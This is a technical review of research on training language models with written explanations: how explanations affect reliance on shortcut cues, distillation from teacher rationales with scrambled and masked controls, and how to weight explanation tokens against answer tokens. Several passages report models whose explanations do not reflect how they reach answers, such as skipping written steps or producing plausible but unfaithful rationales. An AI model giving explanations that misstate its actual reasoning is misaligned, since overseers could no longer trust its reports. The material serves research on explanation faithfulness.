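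SNLI's natural cues are probably on the weaker side of this divide, since a classifier that used all the clues in the hypothesis got only 67% of labels right. Ordinary examples therefore include many exceptions to these cues, and a model can learn the intended feature from them once it has enough labels, as in the parity tasks. With a perfect cue, which has no exceptions, going from 1,000 to 4,000 examples lowered the label-only model's accuracy from 61.4% to 58.8%, while the explanation model gained almost eight points.

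But cue strength can't explain all of these results. Explanations helped Ross and colleagues' BART models a little at 1,000 examples, where the natural cues were weak. With Ludan and colleagues' cue of strength 0.6, more data nearly eliminated the explanation model's deficit, whereas explanations harmed most of Ross and colleagues' models more as the data grew.

Model size also matters. Averaged across the planted cues, explanations raised the score of the smallest GPT-3 in Ludan and colleagues' tests, with 2.7 billion parameters, by 1.8 points and that of the largest by 6.9. Without a cue, explanations lowered the small model's score by 13.2 points and the large one's by 1.8. Ross and colleagues' largest model was smaller than any of these, but within each model family they also found that larger models tended to benefit more.

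Ludan and colleagues' measure of robustness is misleading for very small models. They measure how much a model's accuracy drops from the condition without a cue to the condition with one, and count a smaller drop as more robust. On e-SNLI, BART-base dropped by 30.6 points with labels only and by 2.1 with explanations. But the explanation model's accuracy without the cue was just 46.2%, below the 50% expected from guessing between two equally common answers, so it had little room to fall. With the cue, it was still less accurate than the label-only model (44.1% against 55.0%).

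Ross and colleagues' BART-base did not collapse like this when it learned to write explanations. The order of label and explanation may be one reason, because a small model that writes a poor explanation first must then answer after that text, while a label-first model has already answered. But Ross and colleagues also trained for up to 50 passes through the data, while Ludan and colleagues trained BART for four, and neither team changed the order alone.

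A model can bypass its explanation even when it writes the explanation before the answer. In *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026), models trained on synthetic arithmetic with written steps skipped those steps more often when the problem had a shortcut.

### Later models

Both studies used models that are now several generations old, and more recent work on somewhat newer models measures other things. In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 on 18 tasks to write explanations before its answers, using explanations from GPT-3.5. Accuracy rose by more than 40 points on all four mathematics datasets but fell on 11 of the 18 tasks, mostly easier ones. So the loss of accuracy that Ludan and colleagues saw without a planted cue persists in a model of this size.

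Gui and Ji (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training*, offer a possible reason. If a task involves only a few kinds of logical structure, a model can learn the reasoning from answers alone, so written traces add little. Traces become important when there are many possible structures. They base this argument on a causal model of how the data arise, and it fits the large gains in mathematics.

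Accuracy gains alone don't show that a model has learned from the explanations. *Shape of Thought* (2025) found that models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters improved at mathematics and coding tasks even when every training trace ended in a wrong answer, partly because many of the intermediate steps were sound.

The closest follow-up to Ross and colleagues' work is *Self-Rationalization in the Wild*, by Yang, Glockner and colleagues (2025). They trained T5-large and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo to write a label and then an explanation, and tested them on 19 datasets that differed from the training data. Training on a few hundred examples generally worked about as well as training on the full set.

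The choice of training data had a large effect. With 128 selected examples per label, OLMo scored 51.7 out of 100 on HANS after training on e-SNLI, but 65.9 after training on a fact-checking dataset with explanations from GPT-3. (The score combines precision and recall.) Training OLMo on all of e-SNLI instead of the small selection made its explanations on new datasets worse, and human ratings fell from 0.64 to 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1. Yang and colleagues suspect that the model forgot earlier abilities. All their models wrote explanations, so we can't tell from these results whether models trained on labels alone would have relied more or less on shortcuts.

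### Does the explanation follow the model's behaviour?

Training on human explanations rewards plausible explanations rather than faithful ones, because the model learns to write the reason a person would give, whether or not it used that reason itself. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) instead trained models on explanations of the models' own behaviour.

In one task, Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint such as "Hint: A". The training explanations stated how removing the hint would change the answer. The other tasks tested whether the model judged a moral dilemma differently when the user told it in the first person, and whether its refusals depended on the user's stated role.

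Training changes a model's behaviour, so explanations collected before training go out of date. A model that had only memorised them would keep describing its old behaviour. Guo and colleagues looked at the test cases where the old and new behaviour required different explanations. The trained model's explanation matched its new behaviour in 79% of these cases for hints, 82% for moral dilemmas and 63% for refusals, although no training explanation had described that new behaviour.

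This happened only when a second loss term kept the model's ordinary answers close to the original ones. Without that term, the explanations fitted the old behaviour better. Guo and colleagues use λ for the weight on this second term, and a value of 0.005 was enough. That is equivalent to λ = 200 in the joint objective, where λ is the weight on the explanation loss. The explanation loss can therefore have a much larger weight than the other term, as long as something keeps the model's behaviour close to the original.

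They also found signs that the model used the same internal signals to answer and to explain. They copied hidden-layer values from one question into another, at many positions, and recorded how much each change affected the answer and the explanation. The two effects correlated at 0.89 across positions, compared with 0.53 for the model without the behaviour term.

The explanations need not describe the model perfectly. When Guo and colleagues regenerated them at every training step and deliberately made some wrong, the effect appeared if at least 70% were right and disappeared at 60% or below. Explanations from a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, also worked, even though they agreed with Qwen's on only 53% of examples. However, with these explanations, the trained model described itself correctly 69% of the time, down from 88%. Agreement between explanations and behaviour could not account for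 the results of changing the learning rate, so other conditions matter too.

The trained skill extended to new behaviour. In one experiment, the model learned answers to nonsense questions without any explanations. About 90% of the time, it could then say how a hint affected those answers.

Each model in these experiments dealt with a single kind of cue, and every explanation was a prediction that Guo and colleagues could check by removing the cue. They couldn't check an e-SNLI explanation that way, because it describes the premise and hypothesis rather than the model. The training also isn't meant to stop the model from following hints. The behaviour term keeps its answers close to the original ones, so a model that follows a misleading hint can learn to report this accurately and still keep following it.

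## Small models taught with a larger model's explanations: the scrambled-text control

Paying people to write explanations is expensive, so many developers use a large language model to write them instead. In distillation, a small model (the student) trains on the outputs of a larger one (the teacher). Students often become more accurate when they train on the teacher's explanations as well as its answers. Researchers can investigate why by scrambling the words of each explanation and checking whether the student still improves.

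### Labels and rationales as separate tasks

Hsieh and colleagues first prompt a teacher model, the 540-billion-parameter PaLM, with about ten worked examples, each with a question, a rationale (their word for an explanation) and a label. PaLM then writes a rationale and a label for each new question. One question is how much more carpet somebody needs for an 11-by-15-foot room if they already have 16 square feet. The rationale includes the rule that area is length times width, which a small model might otherwise need many labelled problems to learn.

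The student, a T5 model, learns to output labels and rationales as two separate tasks, marked by the prefixes "[label]" and "[rationale]". Rationales can therefore improve its labels only through the shared weights.

The table shows the accuracy of a 220-million-parameter student on e-SNLI, ANLI (a harder inference dataset), CommonsenseQA, and SVAMP (arithmetic problems). The last row gives the share of the training data that the two-task student used when it beat a label-only student trained on all of it.

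| Training | e-SNLI | ANLI | CommonsenseQA | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 88.4% | 43.6% | 62.2% | 62.6% |
| Rationale and label in one output | 88.9% | 43.5% | 61.4% | 63.0% |
| Rationale and label as separate tasks | 89.5% | 49.6% | 63.3% | 65.5% |
| Data needed with separate tasks | 12.5% | 25% | 75% | 80% |

The reduction in training examples on e-SNLI sounds more impressive than the gain in accuracy, which is only 1.1 points on the full data. When extra examples barely raise accuracy, matching even a small gain can take hundreds of thousands of them. The gain on ANLI is larger, at six points. With a weaker teacher, the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, the gain was still 4.6 points on ANLI but only 0.4 on SVAMP.

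Hsieh and colleagues attribute the gains to the knowledge in the rationales. They can't confirm this from their comparisons, because they didn't train a student on text with the same words as the rationales but no reasoning.

### Scrambled rationales before and after the answer

Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace ran that control in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation* (2024). They gave the teacher, Mistral-7B-Instruct, each training question with its correct answer and had it write a rationale. The students were GPT-2, Phi-1.5 and Gemma-2B. The datasets were CommonsenseQA (five options per question), OpenBookQA (elementary science, four options) and QuaRel (comparisons of physical quantities, two options).

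One QuaRel question is who could probably pitch a baseball faster, a nerd (A) or a bodybuilder (B). In the teacher's rationale, the answer is B "because bodybuilders typically have more strength than nerds", which could help them throw faster. The scrambled version begins "Baseball a faster throw to ability greater a" and ends "bodybuilders because B is answer The".

These are the results for GPT-2:

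| What the student learned to write | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA | QuaRel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 63.1% | 60.2% | 59.1% |
| Rationale, then label | 67.2% | 69.7% | 66.3% |
| Label, then rationale | 70.9% | 70.3% | 71.0% |
| Scrambled rationale, then label | 34.6% | 41.6% | 32.9% |
| Label, then scrambled rationale | 69.6% | 70.2% | 70.6% |

Putting the rationale after the label worked best for all three students on all three datasets. It raised accuracy by an average of 8.3 points over labels alone, and scrambling the rationale's words reduced that gain by only 1.2 points. When the rationale came before the label, scrambling it severely reduced every student's accuracy. Wadhwa and colleagues report a single number per setting without error bars, so differences of under a point mean little, but most of the effects are much larger.

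The scrambled pitcher sentence is almost the original in reverse word order, so many neighbouring words are still next to each other. If much of the training data was scrambled this way, the control disrupted the text less than a random shuffle would have.

A student that writes the label first can stop there at test time, so it gets the higher accuracy without writing a rationale. *Efficient Reasoning Distillation* (2026) also reports strong gains from putting the rationale after the answer, in a 2-billion-parameter video model trained on 900 examples to answer questions about films. Putting the rationale first made the model worse, for example by biasing it towards the last option.

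Wadhwa and colleagues also measured how early the right answer appears in GPT-2's layers, using a tool that turns each hidden layer into a prediction and questions that all the versions answered correctly. The version trained with rationales after the label gave the right label a probability above 0.6 by layer 32 in 80% of these questions. The version trained with rationales before the label reached the same level by layer 39, and the label-only version by layer 44. Training on the rationales therefore changed how the network computes the label, even when it had not yet written any of the rationale.

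### Masks, fillers and key words

To see how much of the text the students need, Wadhwa and colleagues replaced between 10% and 90% of each rationale's tokens with a mask symbol. Masking up to about 20% of the tokens barely reduced accuracy, whether the rationale came before or after the label. When the rationale came before the label, accuracy fell quickly once about 40% of the tokens were masked, and at 60% it was worse than with no rationale. When the rationale came after the label, accuracy stayed above that of training on labels alone until more than 60% of the tokens were masked, and then matched it.

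A rationale also gives the network more tokens to process before it answers, which might help regardless of their content. To test this, the team put a fixed number of meaningless "unknown" tokens before the label. GPT-2's accuracy rose with up to about 11 of them, then levelled off and eventually declined, never reaching the level it had with real rationales.

In the last test, Wadhwa and colleagues kept only the 15 tokens with the highest attribution scores from rationales that averaged 36.3 tokens. They calculated the scores with integrated gradients, a method that gradually changes a neutral input into the actual tokens and adds up each token's effect on the label. In the pitcher example, the remaining words included "bodybuilders", "more", "strength", "throw" and "faster". They also paid people to choose up to 15 words needed to answer the question, and separately tried the 15 words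 most similar to the answer according to Word2Vec, which compares words by the contexts they occur in.

| Text after the label (QuaRel) | GPT-2 | Phi-1.5 | Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 76.8% | 73.4% |
| Full rationale | 71.0% | 81.4% | 78.2% |
| 15 key tokens | 71.3% | 82.7% | 79.0% |
| 15 key tokens, scrambled | 71.5% | 81.8% | 78.9% |
| Words chosen by people | 67.1% | 78.4% | 74.8% |
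| Words similar to the answer | 59.9% | 75.5% | 72.1% |

Fifteen tokens from the rationale, in any order, helped the small model as much as the full rationale did. The tokens that people chose included only 59% of those fifteen and helped less. Words that only resembled the answer did not help, so the extra words apparently have to connect the answer to the question.

### What a network can learn from scrambled text

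When a rationale follows the label, its words are extra training targets. If their order is completely random, any of them could come first, so the network lowers its loss by giving some probability to all of them. To do this for the pitcher, it has to predict "strength" and "throw" from the question and the answer, which requires some representation of what connects those words to the question and the answer.

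Scrambling the words also destroys information. "Bodybuilders have more strength than nerds" and "nerds have more strength than bodybuilders" contain the same words, so the scrambled text doesn't show who is stronger. The students hardly needed that information from the rationale, perhaps because the label already supplies it. A rationale in this position can therefore help by naming relevant concepts, even when its logic is lost.

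*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), a study of models that classify prompts as safe or unsafe, notes that the filler tokens came before the label. It reports finding no control experiments that put after the label either a content-free sentence of the same length or a reason taken from another example.

*Dual-Head Reasoning Distillation* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) includes a control close to the borrowed reason, in which the model trains on rationales from other examples. The classifier reads the network's state at the end of the question, before the rationale begins. A second output, used only during training, learns to write the rationale. On seven language tasks, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters averaged 81.6 points when trained with each example's own rationale, 78.4 when the second output learned only the question and the label, and 65.1 with rationales from other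 examples. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the averages were 87.5, 86.0 and 82.5, in the same order.

Scrambling keeps a rationale's words with their own question, while swapping rationales separates them, so these results fit the idea that the words have to be relevant. But each number comes from a single run, and the drops in score are concentrated in a few tasks. About two thirds of the smaller model's drop below its score without rationales came from one reading task, on which its answers collapsed. Nearly all of the larger model's drop came from a dataset with only 250 training examples.

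These scores are all ordinary accuracies, so they don't show which features the students learned. A student could learn to write "strength" after its answer and still choose the answer from an unrelated cue. Scrambling may also matter more on items where shortcuts fail, as it did for the BART-large model of Ross and colleagues, which also wrote the label first.

### When the answer comes after the text

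When the rationale comes before the answer, bad text in the rationale can spoil the answer. This may explain part of the collapse with scrambled rationales, but some of the collapse probably happened because many outputs contained no usable answer. QuaRel questions have two options, so guessing would score about 50%, yet GPT-2 scored 32.9% and Gemma-2B 20.5%. In the masking test, students often kept producing mask symbols until they reached the length limit.

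Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, avoided this problem by training on traces that were wrong but well formed. A correct trace named the type of question and quoted the relevant fact from a passage. For the wrong traces, a program picked the wrong type and an irrelevant fact. The correct answer followed every trace, whether the trace was correct or wrong.

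| Student and dataset | No trace | Correct traces | Wrong traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, overlapping dates (CoTemp QA) | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, overlapping dates | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, web search questions (MARCO) | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, web search questions | 33.4% | 33.7% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, simple stories (bAbI) | 97.9% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
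| Llama-3.2-1B, simple stories | 96.5% | 94.4% | 86.2% |

Wrong traces before the answer did much less damage than scrambled ones, and on the questions about dates they gave the best results. The exception was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, for which they gave the worst results on that dataset, at 79.3% against 82.9% without traces. One question was where a man worked while he was at a certain university in 1965 and 1966. The small Llama student cited a job at an air force college in 1959, then correctly named a museum where he worked from 1964 to 1975.

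The quoted fact can't have led to that answer. Training on wrong traces paired with right answers rewards a network for getting the answer from the question without using the trace.

Ordinary rationales seem to have more influence. Zhu and colleagues found that rationales before the answer lowered accuracy on most of their tasks. When they replaced the rationales with blank tokens of the same length, the harm disappeared, so the meaning of the text was the cause. They also examined 100 questions that the model trained with rationales got wrong and the label-only model got right. The reasoning was illogical or missed the point in 75 cases and merely repeated the question in 23. The answer contradicted the reasoning in only two.

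*Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) measures this dependence directly in a medical model. It cuts off the model's reasoning after each step, asks for the answer, and records the probability of the option the model chose after its full reasoning. Before any reasoning, that probability was 0.75 in the original model and 0.64 after distillation. The distilled model also settled on its final option slightly later. It was evidently not just choosing an answer and then justifying it.

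Whether the teacher knew the answer also affects what the student learns. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compares teachers that saw the answer with teachers that didn't. A teacher that knows the answer can write towards it without searching, but the student has to search at test time. On problems that all the students solved, students of the informed teachers stated their answer early in the reasoning more often, by 9.4 points. In the study by Wadhwa and colleagues, the teacher knew every answer, and its rationale in the pitcher example named B in the fourth word. A student that imitates this gives its answer before any reason, even when the rationale is placed before the final answer.

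### When a teacher's explanations are worth having

The best order depends on the task. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations Between Question and Answer via Chain-of-Thought Correctness Perception Distillation* (Xie, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reports results for two ways of training Llama-2-7B on rationales for BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult puzzles. Writing the rationale before the answer scored 58.5% on new puzzles of the same kinds, while the separate tasks of Hsieh and colleagues scored 44.6%. On easy school science questions, which were not in the students' training data, the separate tasks did better, with 69.0% against 61.8%. Mistral-7B showed the same pattern. Puzzles that need several dependent steps, like parity, seem to benefit from writing those steps out.

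Zhu and colleagues found that rationales mostly did harm on easier tasks. They fitted a line relating the benefit of rationales placed before the answer to label-only accuracy, and the benefit reaches zero at an accuracy of about 84% (the printed formula needs a minus sign to match their data). The small T5 student doesn't fit this pattern, since it gained nothing from rationale-first training on ANLI even though its label-only accuracy was just 43.6%.

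Distillation may not help recent student models at all, so a study should check this first. Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on teachers' solutions to mathematics problems. In most settings, the students became worse at mathematics than before distillation. Earlier work missed this because it compared only students that had already gone through distillation.

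Kajitsuka and colleagues then chose 15 BIG-Bench Hard tasks on which teachers outscored students by more than 30 points on average, and distillation usually helped on these tasks. When two teachers differed greatly in accuracy, the better one produced students that were at least as good, mainly because it solved more of the training problems and so supplied more usable explanations. The choice of explanations also matters, not just their number. In *Towards Efficient CoT Distillation*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025) selected a smaller set by accuracy, diversity and difficulty, and report an average improvement of 4.6% over their baseline across seven datasets.

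### Distillation against shortcuts from question to answer

Xie and colleagues tried to stop student models from going straight from the question to the answer. One of their examples describes a fuchsia dog leash and asks whether it is turquoise. A student trained in the usual way wrote that the leash was fuchsia, then answered yes.

Their method has two tasks. In one, the student gets a question and writes a correct rationale, the statement that the rationale is right, and the answer. In the other, it gets a question with a wrong rationale, and has to write a correct one instead of an answer. The method also gives each example of the first task a weight proportional to

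exp(−(L_r + L_a + |L_r − L_a|) / τ)

where L_r is the example's loss on the rationale, L_a its loss on the answer, and τ controls how much the weights vary. Xie and colleagues describe the last term in the bracket as a measure of how well rationale and answer match. But the whole bracket equals twice the larger of the two losses, so an example loses weight whenever either part is hard to predict.

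This can work against the method's aim. If a student answers from a cue in the question, the exceptions to that cue have the highest answer loss, but they are also the examples that would teach it not to rely on the cue. Suppose the student gives the correct answer to an exception a probability of 0.05, for a loss of about 3, while the larger loss on a typical example is 0.5. At the τ of 5 that Xie and colleagues used for Llama-2-7B, the exception gets about 37% of the typical example's weight.

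On the puzzles, Llama-2-7B's accuracy rose from 58.5% with ordinary distillation to 60.9% with the weights alone, 63.1% with the two tasks alone, and 69.8% with the weights and tasks together. Its average on four benchmarks outside the training data rose from 40.7% to 48.7%. These results show that the skills transfer better, but the benchmarks don't isolate any particular shortcut.

To assess the reasoning itself, Xie and colleagues asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 whether each rationale supported the student's answer. The share of supporting rationales rose from 74.2% to 81.2%. This measures whether the rationale and answer agree, but a student can produce a matching pair without using one to produce the other. When the team had the student judge its own rationales, it could hardly distinguish correct ones from incorrect ones.

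A better test is to change the text and see whether the answer changes. *Correlation or Causation* (Fu, Bao and colleagues, 2025) replaced models' reasoning with random reasoning, and separately added a wrong suggestion to the question, such as "I think the answer is" followed by an incorrect option. Ideally, the answer should change when the reasoning is replaced and stay the same when the suggestion is added. Distilled models came no closer to this ideal than ordinary language models, whereas reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers moved models towards it.

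## Weighting explanation tokens against answer tokens

Explanations are usually much longer than answers, so when a network trains on both, most of the training signal comes from the explanation. If developers don't choose an explanation weight λ, the lengths of the two parts and the way the training code averages the loss determine it.

### The weight that comes from length

Ordinary language-model training averages the loss over all the tokens the network has to predict. If the label is one token and the explanation is 26, the label makes up 1/27 of those tokens, or 3.7%. A five-token answer after a 2,000-token reasoning trace makes up about 0.25%.

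Let A be the number of answer tokens and R the number of explanation tokens, and let ℓ_A and ℓ_R be the average loss per token in each part. The three common ways of combining them are

summed: A·ℓ_A + λ·R·ℓ_R

averaged per part: ℓ_A + λ·ℓ_R

averaged over all tokens: (A·ℓ_A + R·ℓ_R) / (A + R)

A weight of λ in the summed form has the same effect as λR/A in the per-part form. The last form has no λ, but it balances the two parts as the per-part form does when λ = R/A, and R/A is 26 for the short explanation and 400 for the long trace. So λ = 1 gives the explanation as a whole the same weight as the answer in the per-part form, but 400 times as much in the summed form with the long trace. Weights on attribution penalties and on attention to marked words multiply other quantities, so their values are not comparable with these.

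The answer's weight also depends on whether the loss is averaged over a whole batch or within each example. *VCORE* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) writes the ordinary loss as an average within each example. A one-token answer then gets a weight of 1/11 after a 10-token trace and 1/1001 after a 1,000-token trace, about 91 times less. If the examples on which a shortcut fails tend to have longer traces, this averaging gives less weight to the labels that count against the shortcut.

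The label's share of the gradient also depends on how well the network predicts each token. The error signal from a token is roughly one minus the probability that the network gives to the correct token, so a token it already predicts well contributes almost nothing. Suppose the network gives a probability of 0.5 to the label, 0.99 to 20 of the 26 explanation tokens, and 0.7 to the other six. The errors add up to 0.5 for the label and 2.0 for the explanation, so the label accounts for 20% of the error but only 3.7% of the tokens. If the network then learns a shortcut that raises the label's probability to 0.99, the label's share of the error drops to 0.5%, even though λ is unchanged.

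Even this calculation is rough, because the size of a sum of gradients depends on their directions. Twenty-six gradients of length 1 add up to a length of 26 if they all point the same way, but only about 5 if their directions are unrelated.

### What an explanation step does to the label loss

Let g_label and g_expl be the gradients of the label loss and the explanation loss with respect to the shared weights. With learning rate η, the explanation term moves those weights by −ηλ·g_expl. For a small step, the label loss changes by its gradient times the movement:

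change in L_label ≈ −ηλ⟨g_label, g_expl⟩

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results. Learning to explain lowers the label loss when the inner product is positive, meaning the gradients are aligned, and raises it when the inner product is negative, meaning they are opposed.

In this example, a network has two shared weights, one that strengthens a signal for the word "sleeping" and one that strengthens a signal for a conflict in meaning. The gradient g_label is (−2, −1), so raising either weight lowers the label loss, but raising the first lowers it faster. On a shifted test, where the word points to the wrong label, the gradient is (2, −1). The table uses η = 0.1 and λ = 0.5.

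| Effect of the explanation step | g_expl | ⟨g_label, g_expl⟩ | Change in label loss | Change in loss on the shifted test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthens the meaning signal | (0, −2) | 2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Strengthens the word signal | (−1, 0) | 2 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| Weakens the word signal | (1, 0) | −2 | +0.1 | −0.1 |

The first two explanations lower the label loss by the same amount, but only the first helps on the shifted test. The stock phrase "one cannot do that while asleep" could act like the second, lowering the label loss without helping on the shifted test. The last explanation makes the network better at the intended task but worse at predicting the training labels. A developer who picks λ by accuracy on ordinary validation data would set it to zero for that explanation.

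In this example, the label term also lowers the label loss by η·|g_label|² = 0.5 per step, so the opposed explanation term only slows the decrease to 0.4. A λ of 2.5 would stop the label loss from falling. Later in training, when the label gradient is a tenth as large, a λ of 0.25 would stop it. This is a reason to lower the explanation weight as training goes on, at least if the aim is a low label loss.

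Once a shortcut fits every label, g_label is close to zero, so the inner product is too, whatever the explanation. The label loss then can't show which explanations, or which values of λ, move the network towards the intended feature.

The formula holds only for small steps. The next term in the expansion is ½(ηλ)²c, where c measures how sharply the label loss curves along the explanation gradient. With c = 20, the aligned explanation in the first row changes the label loss by −2ηλ + 10(ηλ)². This change is positive when λ exceeds 2, so a large enough weight can increase the label loss even when the gradients are aligned.

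### Fixed weights

The remaining experiments in this section set or vary the weight on written explanations and traces. They measured accuracy, judged quality or similar scores on ordinary benchmarks, and none used a shifted test unless stated otherwise. They give evidence about the label loss but cannot distinguish between the first two rows of the table.

Hsieh and colleagues include a weight λ in their loss but don't give its value or report testing different values. A copy of their code's instructions on the software catalogue Ecosyste.ms recommends a weight of 0.5 on each loss, which gives the same balance as λ = 1.

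In their comparison of training formats, learning labels and rationales as separate tasks scored six points higher on ANLI than learning both in a single sequence. If the loss averages over the tokens of each output, the label gets half of the total weight when the tasks are separate. In a single sequence, its weight is only its share of the tokens, which is small. Some of the six-point gain could therefore come from the extra weight on the label rather than from separating the tasks.

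Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Maximize Mutual Information for Chain-of-Thought Distillation*, kept the two equal weights and added a third loss, with a weight of 0.1, that rewards the network for predicting similar words in its label and rationale outputs, so that the two tasks share more information. They report no other weights.

With a 220-million-parameter T5 student, the third loss raised accuracy from 49.6% to 51.2% on ANLI and left e-SNLI unchanged. On the arithmetic problems of SVAMP, accuracy rose from 65.5% to 68.0%, a gain of five problems out of 200. Changing the loss's measure of similarity had a larger effect, lowering ANLI accuracy to 42.0%, below the 43.6% of a student trained on labels alone.

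Chen and colleagues also had GPT-4 grade 50 rationales per dataset and correlated the grades with whether the student's label was right. On SVAMP, the third loss raised the correlation from 0.12 to 0.42. On e-SNLI, the correlation was 0.05 without the third loss and 0.03 with it. A student can evidently get the labels right about equally often whether its explanations are good or bad, though 50 examples can't rule out a modest link.

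*Few Shot Rationale Generation using Self-Training with Dual Teachers* (Veerubhotla, Poddar and colleagues, 2023) is the clearest case of a weight chosen to offset the length of explanations. The method starts from 100 examples with explanations per class. One teacher model learns to predict labels and another learns to explain a given label. The teachers then annotate a large set of unlabelled inputs, and a student learns to write a label followed by an explanation.

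The student's loss sums over tokens, with a weight w on each label token and 1 − w on each explanation token. Veerubhotla and colleagues chose w by grid search, using validation scores and the average length of the explanations. The table converts their choices of w to the other conventions.

| Dataset | Label tokens | Explanation tokens | w | Label's share of the weight, before and after | Equivalent λ, averaged per part |
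|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 2.0 | 16.8 | 0.8 | 11% → 32% | 2.1 |
| ComVE (choosing the sensible sentence) | 2.0 | 26.0 | 0.8 | 7% → 24% | 3.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 | 14.5 | 0.9 | 12% → 54% | 0.8 |

On two datasets, the explanation still gets most of the weight when w is 0.8, even though that value seems to favor the label strongly. The same w also balances the label and explanation differently on e-SNLI and ComVE because their explanations differ in length.

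The paper doesn't report scores for the rejected values. The finished student was more accurate than a model trained only on the starting examples, by 1.4 points on e-SNLI, 5.8 on ComVE and 10.0 on CommonsenseQA, but the teachers and the unlabelled data also contributed to these gains.

Another weight in the same system affects whether explanations depend on the label. It applies to an extra loss, weighted at only 0.0001, that hides the label from the explaining teacher and penalises it for being confident about what to write. Veerubhotla and colleagues changed the student's label and checked whether it wrote a different explanation for each label. On average it did so for 88.7% of inputs, compared with 78.4% without the extra loss. It is useful for the explanation to follow the label, but a label that comes from a shortcut would also get a fitting explanation.

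### A sweep that found no trend

Just and colleagues, who added rationales to preference training, varied the weight on the rationale loss. Their total loss is the usual preference loss plus γ times the rationale loss, so γ corresponds to λ. They used γ = 2 in the main runs and tried six values from 1 to 10 on three models of about 7 billion parameters each. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred each model's response to that of a model trained on preferences alone.

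| Model | Rationales | γ = 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | general | 62 | 61 | 63 | 61 | 62 | 60 |
| Mistral-7B | detailed | 64 | 66 | 63 | 61 | 60 | 62 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | general | 55 | 62 | 57 | 55 | 57 | 56 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | detailed | 56 | 56 | 57 | 60 | 57 | 59 |
| Zephyr-7B | general | 58 | 55 | 55 | 57 | 55 | 57 |
| Zephyr-7B | detailed | 48 | 49 | 51 | 51 | 50 | 51 |

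The numbers in the table each have an error of up to 3 points and show no apparent trend. For Zephyr, changing the kind of rationale made more difference than changing its weight tenfold.

The range of the sweep may explain why. As written, the rationale loss sums over tokens, so a 100-token rationale with an average loss of 1 per token contributes 100 at γ = 1, while the preference loss starts at about 0.7. If the code follows the formula, the rationale makes up over 99% of the loss at every setting. The sweep omits smaller values of γ, where the preference loss would have a real influence.

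Another result from Just and colleagues is more relevant to feature learning. Preference training can teach a model that longer responses are better. On one dataset, the model trained without rationales wrote responses with an average length of 2,021, against 364 for the model trained with them. This could mean that the model trained with rationales relied less on length as a cue. But many of the rationales praise short answers, so it may have learned to prefer short responses instead. Just and colleagues also asked the judge for the more "concise" response, which favours a model that writes short responses when win rates are measured. They report these lengths for their main runs but not across the sweep.

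### Moving weight from the trace to the answer

In *Balanced Thinking*, Perek, Wiesel and colleagues (2026) study models that write a reasoning trace before answering questions about images. In the dataset they use, the average trace is about 150 times as long as the average answer. In one of their examples, a model trained in the ordinary way counted two gas planets out of eight but still concluded that half of the planets are mostly gas.

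Their method averages the loss separately over the trace and the answer. The answer keeps a weight of 1, while the trace's weight falls from 1 to 0.5 along a cosine curve:

w(t) = 0.5 + 0.25·(1 + cos(πt/T))

where t is the current step and T is the total number of steps. The weight is 0.75 halfway through and changes slowly at both ends.

On one of the models, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, they also tested a fixed weight of 1 on both the trace and the answer. On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, ordinary training gave 85.0%, fixed weights 85.18% and the schedule 85.52%. If the traces in this subset are as long as the average, going from ordinary training to fixed weights cuts the trace's weight relative to the answer by a factor of about 150. That change produced only about four more correct answers on the 2,017 test questions.

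The schedule's small advantage over the fixed setting could come from its lower weight alone. Its average weight is lower and its final weight is much lower, and the comparison does not include a fixed weight of 0.75 or 0.5.

The schedule mattered more when reinforcement learning followed. Perek and colleagues reached 85.82% on ScienceQA starting from the scheduled model, against 84.23% from the model with fixed weights and 85.08% from ordinary training. They think fixed weights leave the boundary between trace and answer less distinct, which makes the rewards noisier, but they did not test this.

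The schedule improved accuracy by up to 2.4 points across the three models, but it also made them more likely to reach an answer. Outputs without an answer count as wrong. The last column of the table divides accuracy by the share of outputs that contain an answer. Each cell lists the result for ordinary training first, then the result for the schedule.

| Model | Dataset | Accuracy | Outputs without an answer | Accuracy when there is an answer |
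|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B | ScienceQA | 80.2% / 82.6% | 4.8% / 2.8% | 84.2% / 85.0% |
| LLaVA-7B | IconQA (diagrams) | 67.5% / 68.3% | 2.5% / 0.3% | 69.2% / 68.5% |
| Gemma-3-4B | ScienceQA | 85.8% / 85.9% | 2.9% / 2.1% | 88.4% / 87.7% |
| Gemma-3-4B | IconQA | 64.8% / 65.8% | 2.2% / 1.7% | 66.3% / 67.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | ScienceQA | 85.0% / 85.5% | 2.3% / 1.5% | 87.0% / 86.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | IconQA | 71.4% / 71.9% | 0.6% / 0.5% | 71.8% / 72.3% |

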